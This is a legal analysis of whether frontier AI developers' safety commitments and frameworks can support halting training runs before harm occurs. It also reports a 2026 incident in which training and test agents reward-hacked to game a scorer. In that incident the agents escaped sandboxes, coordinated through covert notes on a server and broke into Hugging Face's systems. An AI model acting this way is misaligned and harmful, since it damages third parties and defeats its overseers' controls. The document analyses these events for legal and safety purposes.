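# The legal basis for pausing frontier AI training runs under earlier safety commitments

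## Training runs, safety commitments and the question of stopping before harm

A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available, decide for themselves when a run starts and stops. Several of them have also signed or published safety commitments, which set out, before any dispute arises, what a company will do about AI risk. Some of these commitments provide for stopping development if a model proves too dangerous for its safeguards. Lawyers, regulators and judges now face the practical question of whether such a commitment can justify halting a run when nobody can prove that harm is imminent.

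The main difficulty is timing. Courts are most comfortable dealing with injuries that have already happened, but a halt to training is of little use unless it comes before the injury. The earlier it comes, the weaker the evidence that anyone would have been hurt.

### How a training run works

Training starts with pre-training, usually the largest stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. For a language model, the data is mostly text and code. Pre-training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model predicts the next fragment of text well. Developers then train the model further, a stage known as post-training. In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes post-training as the part "where much of a model's behavior is shaped".

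Much of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL). The developer gives the model a task and lets it make many attempts, and a program or a second model grades each one. The training process then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Many tasks now involve tools such as a web browser or a command line, and a model that uses such tools over many steps is called an agent. Agents in training normally run inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep their actions from affecting the outside world. Developers also test intermediate versions of a model, so training and testing overlap.

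RL with tools can cause harm before a model is released, because the model acts on real computers while it trains and because the grading can reward the wrong behaviour. In one example from OpenAI's technical report, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice social media site. The interface offered no way to set the time, so the agent, having discovered that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time stamp directly. It received a positive reward, which made similar conduct more likely in future. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend. In a later review, OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more frequent during one run.

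Research settings also tend to have weaker protections than products. Developers switch off some safeguards when they want to measure the most a model can do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in a test built after the incident, a model's tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold once the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. If the company's own measurement is even roughly right, a model can be far more dangerous inside the laboratory than in a customer's hands. A law that applies only at release would miss this danger, and would never cover a model that the developer does not plan to release.

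### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The breach happened during testing, but the behavior behind it had first appeared in training runs two months earlier.

According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run on 8 May had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files, although its sandbox had no internet connection. It tried to break into Artifactory, a server that supplied the agents with software packages, and failed. Four days later, in another run, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the same server asking other agents to upload it. On 13 May an agent in the same experiment, this time with permitted internet access, used a Hugging Face user's exposed access token to look for the file. By 26 May agents were trading notes on the server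 and had exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around then.

A month later, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. The staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Heavy agent traffic then knocked out the server on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, although its incident response leaders had not understood what the notes meant, and testing resumed on 7 July.

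The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may have no solution. Agents stuck on such tasks found a new way to leave each other messages on 8 July and got back onto the internet. By 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's production systems. They eventually ran code on 41 of the workers behind its dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running here with reduced safeguards, also took part. OpenAI did not link the breach to its agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

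Three outside investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking for the solutions to their tasks, while the investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. On either account, the agents were trying to get a better test score, and no person had told them to attack anybody.

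The outside investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, dates set by OpenAI, and so left out the earlier incidents in training. This gap matters for any argument about halting training because the public's information about the May runs comes only from OpenAI. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the investigation, although the investigators state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

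A halt in May might have prevented the breach. The agents that reopened the message board in July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use, and OpenAI believes that training reinforced the habit of improvised communication. But a better-sealed sandbox might have been as effective as a halt. OpenAI's documents, published on the same day, differ slightly on how far the company was at fault. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its shorter public account that they "should have", which would better support an injured party's case.

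Before the breach, METR had documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies, The Decoder reported. Also in July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which argues that society may need "the option to buy time" and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. By mid-November, several states and a group of nonprofits had gone to court to seek limits on model development.

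### Three ways to stop a run

A pause is a temporary halt to some or all training of a model, with a stated condition for resuming. The same halt can occur in three quite different legal situations.

A company may pause training voluntarily. After the breach, OpenAI suspended RL on its latest models intended for deployment. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company later postponed pre-training its next model from November to January. In each case, the company chose the scope of the pause and could decide when to resume. Announcing a pause does not by itself give outsiders a right to it.

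A business partner, a shareholder or a regulator that polices deceptive statements may instead ask a court to hold a company to its own promise. The company has already written down both the warning sign and the response, so the claimant does not need a general theory of how dangerous AI is. The claimant must show that the text is firm enough to count as a promise, that a rule of law gives it force, and that the event triggering the duty to pause has occurred. The company may also try to rewrite the text. Firstpost reported that in February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a clause that had required it to pause or delay training when a model's abilities outran its safety controls. Whether a company can escape a promise in this way depends on who had already acquired rights under it.

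The third possibility is that a state orders a halt under its own power. The state needs a statute or another recognised source of public authority, but it doesn't need a promise from the developer, so it can reach developers that never signed anything. Florida's attorney general has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing models without independent approval, and his motion uses the company's own safety warnings as evidence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. Such statements can help prove that a danger exists even if they are not binding promises.

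### Why courts wait, and the dispute over waiting

Anyone who wants a run stopped quickly will usually seek a preliminary injunction, a court order that requires or forbids conduct until the case is decided. Courts normally grant one only if the harm is imminent or at least likely, and only if it is irreparable, meaning that money paid later could not make up for it. They set these conditions because nothing has yet been proved at trial, and a developer that wins its case after a six-month halt cannot recover the lost time. Judges are also wary of ruling on events that may never occur, since some people sincerely predict disaster from almost any new technology.

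Critics object that with AI the test is met too late, and the July breach gives them considerable support. Three days passed between the new message board and the first commands on Hugging Face's machines, and until the breach the relevant evidence was inside OpenAI. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, so even the victim could not have named a defendant. One OpenAI employee, commenting in a personal capacity alongside *Pacing the Frontier*, expects margins for error to become "increasingly small" under international competition. In their complaint, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, the nonprofits add the fairness argument that no other industry may treat its own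 development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

This dispute rests on a disagreement about how to treat small chances of very large losses. In an invented example, one risk is a 60% chance of losing $10 million, an average loss of $6 million, and another is a 2% chance of losing $10 billion, an average loss of $200 million. A test that requires harm to be likely covers the first risk but not the second, even though the second has the larger average loss. Critics consider this a plain error. Defenders reply that the 60% might come from accident records while the 2% is somebody's opinion, and that a large enough imagined loss would justify stopping anything. Even observers with some sympathy for the lawsuits share part of this worry. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence that AI systems get around safety controls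 credible but calls the complaint's claims of existential threat speculative.

Those who want to protect lawful business from speculation can also cite the events of May. A failed break-in and a few notes on a server did not look like the start of a serious intrusion, and OpenAI reports that reward hacking occurs in all current frontier language models. A court that stopped a run at every such sign would stop nearly every run. The record of 2026 supports the critics on speed and access to evidence, but it does not show that a judge could have identified the dangerous run in advance.

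An earlier safety commitment could reduce a court's need to predict harm. If a developer has already named a measurable warning sign and said what it will do when the sign appears, the court can ask whether the sign appeared and whether the developer did what it said. But the law may not give the commitment any force, and a court may still require separate proof of harm before ordering a halt.

### An invented case: Company A

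In this hypothetical case, Company A, a frontier developer, signed a public commitment not to continue training a model past a named cyber-capability threshold unless stated safeguards were in place. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a commitment or law requires safeguards or a halt. Here, the threshold is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems without human help. The promised safeguards are an isolated network for the run and live monitoring of every agent in it.

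During the RL stage, Company A's own test shows that the model has crossed the threshold, and both safeguards are missing. The agents have not touched any outside system, nobody has been hurt, and no expert can say whether or when anybody will be. Company A knows the test result and continues the run.

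## Reading a commitment: does it promise a pause?

A developer can publish a long safety document without promising to stop anything. The texts that AI companies have signed or issued since 2023 mix promises with plans, recommendations and statements of belief, and people tend to call all of them "commitments". Six questions help separate the promises from the rest.

1. Who promised? A company can bind only itself. Declarations that states sign with one another do not bind a developer, and neither does an open letter from its employees.
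2. To whom? A promise to a named customer or government gives that party something to point to. A promise to the public at large may leave nobody entitled to complain.
3. What act did the company promise? Stopping a training run, withholding a release, adding safeguards, testing and reporting are all different acts.
4. What triggers the duty? The trigger is the fact that, under the text, brings the duty to pause into effect. A score on a named test is easier to prove than "unacceptable risk".
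5. Who decides that the trigger has occurred? If only the company's own assessment counts, an outsider has to show that the company made that assessment or dishonestly avoided it.
6. May the company change the text alone? If it may, the promise could disappear just when it starts to cost something, and in contract law there may be little left to enforce.

Most of the documents promise something other than a pause in training. For instance, a promise to withhold a release would not have covered the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

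### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies followed in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) records that Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

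ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists, as one of the commitments' broad headings, ensuring that products are safe before introducing them to the public. Taken alone, that heading might support a duty to hold back an unsafe product, but the acts listed under the commitments are more modest. According to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), they include internal and external testing before release, investment in cybersecurity, labelling of AI-generated content and sharing information about risks. The list sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, and it ties the testing to release. A company could therefore complete any training run without breaking the commitments.

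### The Seoul clause on not developing a model

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) went further than the previous text. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, agreed to it in May 2024. Each undertook to publish its own safety framework by the next AI summit, in France. A safety framework sets capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each one.

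Paragraph IV has two provisions about stopping, which differ in strength. First, each company must set out the processes it intends to follow if a model's risks reach its thresholds, including processes to develop the model further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Second, in the extreme case where mitigations "cannot be applied" to keep the risks below the thresholds, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

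"Develop" very probably includes continuing a training run that has already started. Paragraph I provides for risk assessment before and during training, as appropriate, which implies that risk matters at that stage. It would also be odd to read "develop" to exclude the process that produces the model.

The word "cannot" is a bigger problem, because a developer that could install a safeguard but hasn't is not, strictly, in the extreme case. The softer language about processes does cover that developer. Paragraph VI also requires companies to adhere to their commitments in paragraphs I to V, so a company that has published such a process cannot easily dismiss it as a mere intention.

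The Seoul text favours the companies on the remaining questions. They set the thresholds themselves, with input from trusted actors such as their home governments "as appropriate", and they assess whether a model has crossed them. The text also says that it should be possible to assess whether a breach has occurred, which counts against thresholds too vague to test. It names no party to whom the companies owe performance, although they do owe governments and the public some transparency.

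The companies' approaches to meeting three stated outcomes "may evolve in the future", provided that the companies explain the changes publicly. The first outcome is that they effectively manage risk, so a company could replace one method of keeping risk below the threshold with another. A company could also argue that this flexibility lets it drop its halt process altogether, but it would struggle to present abandoning all limits as a new approach to managing risk effectively.

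### Anthropic before and after version 3.0

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. The version in force from May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), describes the original policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep risks below acceptable levels. Under the policy, if a model in pre-training matched one that already required stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would pause training until that security was ready. This was a promise to stop a run, and its trigger did not require proof of imminent harm. Anthropic itself judged whether the trigger had occurred.

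Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The demanding safety standards now appear mostly among the recommendations, as things a frontier developer "should" do, and Anthropic writes of these that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

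The reasoning is coherent, and employees across the industry made a similar point about competition in *Pacing the Frontier*. But a company that is far ahead can wait without losing its lead, even if it never promised to. A promise would have changed what the company did only when it was not far ahead, and the reasoning removes the unconditional promise in that case.

A narrower duty to delay survives in an appendix on competitors. It applies in two scenarios:

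- Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if the company no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument of its own. It will then delay until it matches or exceeds those competitors' overall reduction of risk.

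Neither scenario applies if Anthropic is in a close race and even one serious competitor has poor safeguards. The company had this situation in mind when it rewrote the policy, and it seems the most likely one, since several developers are near the frontier. Another entry in the appendix covers the case where a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. In that case, the company promises a significant effort but expressly does not promise to delay.

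The definition of "highly capable" narrows the duty again. Under version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, replaced this with two alternatives. Either the models could stand in for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In the policy's example, computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, an effective gain of nine times. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, a gain of 81 times (9 × 9). Outsiders could estimate some of these figures, but most of the evidence would be inside the company. The policy's table of thresholds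 covers chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that could commit sabotage in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but it has no threshold for cyber capability as such.

In version 3.4, Anthropic also states that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer even outside the listed scenarios. This commits Anthropic only to consider a pause, although it sounds like a partial return to the old promise. Anthropic could keep the commitment by seriously discussing a pause and then deciding to continue. The passage does make clear that the policy leaves Anthropic free to pause whenever it likes, as it did after the summer's incidents.

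Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees aspects of the company's governance, must also approve if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its rivals' models are dangerous anyway. The board may change the policy after consulting the Trust, and no outsider has to agree. Anthropic issued four further versions between April and July 2026. The remaining firm commitments are largely procedural, such as publishing a risk report every three to six months. Those reports may later provide evidence for a claim, but publishing them does not require Anthropic to pause a training run.

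### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has also moved away from an express bar on development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which the company called a living document, allowed further development only of models whose risk after safeguards was "high" or lower, which ruled out any model still rated "critical". The April 2025 revision, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, uses two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. If a model under development reaches Critical, the company also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

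The sentence about Critical models covers training, but it is not quite a promise to pause. Someone seeking a halt would argue that safeguards are a requirement of development, so developing without them breaks the framework and OpenAI must stop until they are ready. OpenAI could answer that only the deployment sentence contains the word "until," so it may add safeguards while the run continues. The argument for a halt seems stronger when the safeguards are wholly missing than when most are in place and the dispute is over whether they "sufficiently minimize" the danger.

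Inside OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards. It makes recommendations but does not have the final say, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains. The summer of 2026 offers an example of a company deciding for itself whether a trigger has been met. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. The company had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. Neither phrase quite amounts to a finding that Astra has crossed it, and the framework's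 duty applies to a model that "reaches" the Critical level. OpenAI acted cautiously on this evidence, but a less cautious company could have used the same uncertainty to justify continuing.

On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). There may be good reasons for this, since most of the document dated from 2023 and developers learn things from real systems that forecasts miss. But when a company rewrites a threshold as its model reaches it, people may suspect that the old one had become inconvenient. Anyone relying on the framework needs to record which version was in force on the day of the trigger.

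In September 2026 OpenAI took the position that safety cases should be required before frontier RL runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This is an important change because the developer would have to justify continuing, and nobody would have to prove that harm was coming. But OpenAI's position is a recommendation, and anyone who wanted to hold the company to it would have to show that it had adopted the rule for its own runs. The statement is more useful as evidence of what a leading developer considers prudent.

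Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) also relies on safety cases, but mainly for decisions about deployment. When a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before an external launch and, for some levels concerned with automated AI research, before large-scale internal deployment. This review can keep a finished model out of use without stopping the training run that produces it. Under the first version, from May 2024, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would either put further deployment or development on hold or adopt additional protocols, and the second option left it a way to continue.

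### The White House Accord, clause by clause

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Yeni Şafak, *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's wording.

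The opening makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely. It then calls for internal processes that promptly identify and resolve issues. Four layers of controls and audits follow.

The first layer is internal controls. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, "during training and deployment" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which seems to be a response to the events of July. Unlike the 2023 commitments, this layer applies directly to training.

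The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and ensures that the company fixes any problems. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The auditor therefore does not certify that a given model is safe to train. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The fourth layer is an independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

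In the rest of the document, the signatories say the companies will meet to establish standards and best practices, and accept that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law. They close by saying that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law ever requires the controls. That line reads most like a promise, but "this" refers to the controls and audits.

The accord does not expressly require a halt. It sets no capability threshold and names no event after which training must stop. The case for an implied halt would rest on the word "ensure" and the repeated duty to remedy problems. If a model is breaking into computers during a run and nobody can prevent it while the run continues, stopping may be the only remedy left. That argument has some force in an emergency, but it can't establish a general duty to pause when a model reaches a dangerous level of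 ability. At least five of the six companies had already accepted the Seoul clause on not developing a model, so they knew how to write such a promise but left it out of this accord.

Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October. On 3 December its members met the companies, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI, and the White House announced dates. They appear in a Reuters report carried by CNA (2026):

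- By 31 December 2026 the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027 they committed to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date in January they "will aim to have" the independent board committee meet to review compliance.

None of the milestones concerns stopping a training run. Companies "agreed" to the December steps and "committed" to the January standards, but they only "aim" to hold the board meeting, which is a weaker promise. The order is also a little awkward, since the auditor may arrive a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and setting deadlines does not make it binding.

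One federal text could not be checked for a promise to pause because it had not been made public. In September an advocacy coalition asked the president to publish the voluntary framework behind his 2 June executive order on government review of frontier systems. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a confidential process. If the framework contained a promise to pause, the public could not have relied on it.

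### The texts compared

The table groups the texts by whether they include a promise to stop training. A text in the "no" rows may still help a claimant find evidence, particularly if it requires the company to test and keep records.

| Promise to stop training? | Text | Promised act | Trigger | Who decides | Can the company change it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, until February 2026 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Not to train or deploy | Safeguards inadequate for the model's abilities | Anthropic | Yes, and it did |
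| Yes, in the extreme case | Seoul commitments | Not to develop or deploy | No mitigation can keep risk below the threshold | The company | It may change its approach, with public reasons |
| Yes, in two scenarios | Anthropic, version 3.0 | To delay development and deployment | A clear lead, or competitors that are all demonstrably careful | Anthropic | Yes, with board approval |
| By implication only | OpenAI, framework of 2025 | To apply safeguards during development | Critical capability | OpenAI | Yes; it announced a rewrite in August 2026 |
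| No, a recommendation | OpenAI's position of September 2026 | To require a safety case before an RL run continues | A frontier RL run | Depends on how the rule is adopted | Yes |
| No, limits on use | Google DeepMind, framework of 2025 | To review a safety case before launch and some internal use | Critical capability level | Google DeepMind | Yes |
| No, testing and reporting | White House commitments of 2023 | To test, secure, label and share information | Mainly a coming release | The company | No set procedure |
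| No, controls and audits | White House Accord | To monitor, audit and remedy | None for a halt | The company and its board | The companies develop the standards together |

### What Company A promised

Company A's commitment is clearer than any of these. The company itself signed it and promised not to continue training past the threshold without the safeguards. Company A would have a weak argument that "training" meant only pre-training and so excluded the RL stage. RL can increase a model's abilities, and it would be strange to monitor a cyber threshold during pre-training but ignore it in the stage where agents use real tools.

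The trigger has two parts, the crossed threshold and the missing safeguards, and both are matters of fact. The commitment doesn't require imminent harm, so the experts' inability to predict harm doesn't prevent the duty from arising. Company A's own test shows that the threshold was crossed, so there is no competing assessment to dispute. The result would be less certain if the commitment had applied only when the company "determines" that the model is dangerous, because management could then have delayed the determination.

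The same facts would lead to different answers under the other texts. Under Anthropic's current policy, a cyber result alone would not trigger a delay. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if the threshold matched the Critical level, the missing safeguards would breach a requirement, which would imply a pause. Under the Seoul text, Company A could argue that the safeguards are available but not installed, and a claimant would have to rely on the softer language about processes. Under the White House Accord, the missing monitoring would be a failure of controls that Company A would have to correct, but it would have no express duty to stop in the meantime.

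The wording also determines how long the pause lasts. Company A must stop this run and may resume it once the network is isolated and every agent is under live monitoring. The commitment does not cover the company's other models, and it is no basis for demanding a six-month pause if the engineers can do the work in two weeks.

The commitment contains no terms on amendment, so Company A may try to withdraw it now that the test result is in, though a change made after the trigger looks much worse than one made a year earlier. The company also made its promise to the public, which makes it harder to tell who can enforce it. A customer with the same words in a signed contract could argue that the company made the promise to them, but a member of the public who read those words on a website may have no right to demand a pause, even though the promise plainly calls for one.

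## Enforcing the promise: contract, reliance and company charters

A promise to stop training is of little use in court unless the law lets a particular person enforce it. In the United States, that right usually comes from contract law, which each state's courts have developed. Many judges start from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the rules by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement is not itself law, but state courts have adopted much of it.

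A claimant suing for breach of contract does not have to prove that AI is dangerous. But a contract claim is difficult because companies made most of their safety pledges to nobody in particular and received nothing definite in return.

### A public pledge as a contract

A contract needs an agreement, terms definite enough for a court to apply, and consideration, which is something each side gives in exchange for what the other gives or promises.

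A company can make an offer to the whole world. In the English case of *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), the maker of a flu remedy advertised £100 to anyone who used it as directed and still fell ill. Mrs Carlill accepted the offer by using the remedy, caught flu and won her £100. A safety framework on a website doesn't require its readers to do anything, so they have no way to accept it. The White House commitments of 2023 and the accord of 2026 at least had a government as the other party. But a court will not find a contract where the parties made clear that they did not want legal consequences, and words such as "voluntary" suggest that they did not.

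Definiteness is less of an obstacle than it first appears. Under section 33 of the Restatement, terms are certain enough if a court can tell from them whether somebody broke the promise and what remedy would be appropriate. A pledge not to train past a stated score on a named test without two named safeguards would easily meet this standard, while a pledge to avoid "unacceptable risk" probably would not. The Seoul commitments fall in between, because each company sets its own thresholds in a separate document, which a court would have to read together with the commitments.

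Most public pledges fail as contracts for lack of consideration. A company may well gain from publishing a pledge, through a better reputation or gentler treatment by regulators, but a gain counts as consideration only if somebody gave it in exchange for the promise. A government that claimed to have held back from regulating because the companies had signed would need to show an actual bargain, and officials can rarely promise that a legislature will not act. The signatories of the 2026 accord also accepted that its steps might become law, which is hard to reconcile with a bargain to avoid regulation.

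### The same words in a signed agreement

A signed agreement would remove most of these difficulties. Suppose a government testing institute agrees to lend Company A its security experts and keep the results confidential. In return, Company A promises not to train past the cyber threshold without the two safeguards. Each side has given something, the promise is clearly owed to the institute, and the agreement can specify the test, the court and the remedy.

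A signature alone does not guarantee any of this. Parties often sign a memorandum of understanding because they want to record their plans without being bound, and many such documents include a sentence to that effect. A testing agreement may also give an institute only access to a model. An institute with a firm right to examine a dangerous model, but no right to have the training run stopped, can do little more than report its concerns.

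A government that buys AI services can require the developer to promise to pause as a condition of the purchase, then withhold payment or end the contract if the developer breaks that promise. Many federal contracts also let the contracting officer halt work for up to 90 days. That power covers only work under the contract, which normally excludes a developer's own training run, even if the government later buys the resulting model. A government that wants control over training therefore has to write it into the contract. Otherwise it can buy from another developer, but the run can continue.

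### Reliance without a bargain

Promissory estoppel can make a promise enforceable without consideration. Under section 90 of the Restatement, the claimant must show that the company made a promise, that it should reasonably have expected people to act on the promise, that somebody acted or held back because of it, and that only enforcement can avoid injustice.

Several groups might try to show reliance on a promise to pause:

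- A customer who chose the developer over a cheaper rival because of the promise, and built its own systems around the developer's model, has a plausible case. Emails or a purchasing memo that mention the promise would help a good deal.
- A company that gave the developer's agents access to its computers, and spent less on its own defences as a result, could also point to a cost.
- An employee who turned down another job because of the safety policy has a more personal form of reliance, although the company may answer that it did not expect the policy to influence such decisions.
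- A member of the public who simply felt reassured has probably not relied on the promise in the legal sense, because they did nothing differently.

Courts can be sceptical of corporate assurances, as the Michigan case *Charter Township of Ypsilanti v. General Motors* (1993) shows. The township had granted General Motors tax relief for its Willow Run plant, and company representatives had spoken of continued production and jobs there. When the company decided to move the work to Texas, a trial judge ordered it to keep the work at Willow Run. The Michigan Court of Appeals reversed the order within months. It held that the statements expressed the hopes any company offers when seeking a tax break, and that the township could not reasonably rely on them as a promise. An AI developer would likewise describe its safety framework as an expression of hopes. The comparison is weaker where the developer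 has named a measurable trigger and used the words "we will not", because General Motors had never said anything so definite.

Even a successful claimant may not get a pause. Section 90 allows a court to limit the remedy as justice requires, and judges sometimes award only the money the claimant spent in reliance. A customer that spent $3 million adapting its systems could recover that sum while the training run continues.

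### People outside the contract

The people most exposed to a dangerous training run will usually not be parties to any contract restricting it. Contract law sometimes lets outsiders sue as third-party beneficiaries, but they must show more than that performance would have helped them. In California, under *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), they must also show that a motivating purpose of the contract was to benefit them, and that allowing the claim would fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations.

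Government contracts are particularly hard for outsiders to enforce, since almost everything a government buys is meant to help the public in some way. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), companies had taken federal money to train and employ jobless residents of a poor district in Los Angeles. The companies fell well short, and residents sued. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim because the government had aimed to improve the district as a whole and had provided its own limited remedies. An outsider who fears a cyberattack has even less chance than those residents, whom the contract described as future employees.

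The parties can avoid the problem by naming the outsiders and giving them a right to sue. For instance, a testing agreement might let the hosts of software repositories enforce the promise to isolate the network. Developers have little reason to offer such a term, so a government would probably have to insist on it.

### The right to change the promise

Contract lawyers call a promise illusory if the company may cancel it at any moment, and an illusory promise cannot serve as consideration for what the other side gives. A power to amend also weakens a reliance claim, because a reader who knows that the board may rewrite the policy next month cannot easily claim to have counted on it for years.

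Courts put some limits on such powers. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the telephone company had told its managers that it would find them other posts if their jobs disappeared, then ended the policy some years later. The California Supreme Court allowed this, but held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite length only after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice, and without taking away benefits that employees have already earned.

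If a court applied similar conditions to a safety commitment, a developer could withdraw it before its model crossed the threshold but not afterward, because the other side would already have a right to a pause. The analogy is untested and applies only where there is a contract. Most readers of Anthropic's earlier policy had no contract with the company on that point, so its removal of the pause clause in February 2026 broke no duty to them under contract law. A customer whose signed agreement included the old clause would still have had that right.

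### Acting before the breach

Contract law sometimes lets people sue before the promised date. In *Hochster v De la Tour* (1853), an English traveller hired a courier for a tour starting in June, then told him in May that he was no longer wanted. The court let the courier sue before June. Lawyers call the traveller's refusal anticipatory repudiation, a clear sign before performance is due that a party will not keep its contract. American courts accept the same rule. The sign may be a plain statement or an act that leaves the party apparently unable to perform, and the threatened breach must be serious.

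Even without a repudiation, a party with reasonable grounds to expect a serious breach may demand adequate assurance that the other side will perform, under section 251 of the Restatement. If the other side fails to provide it within a reasonable time, the party may treat that failure as a repudiation. The rule began with sales of goods, and courts differ on how far it extends beyond them. New York's highest court applied it to a 25-year electricity contract in *Norcon Power Partners v. Niagara Mohawk* (1998), reasoning that the parties to a long and complicated deal cannot provide for every concern in advance. A multi-year testing agreement is closer to that contract than to a one-off sale.

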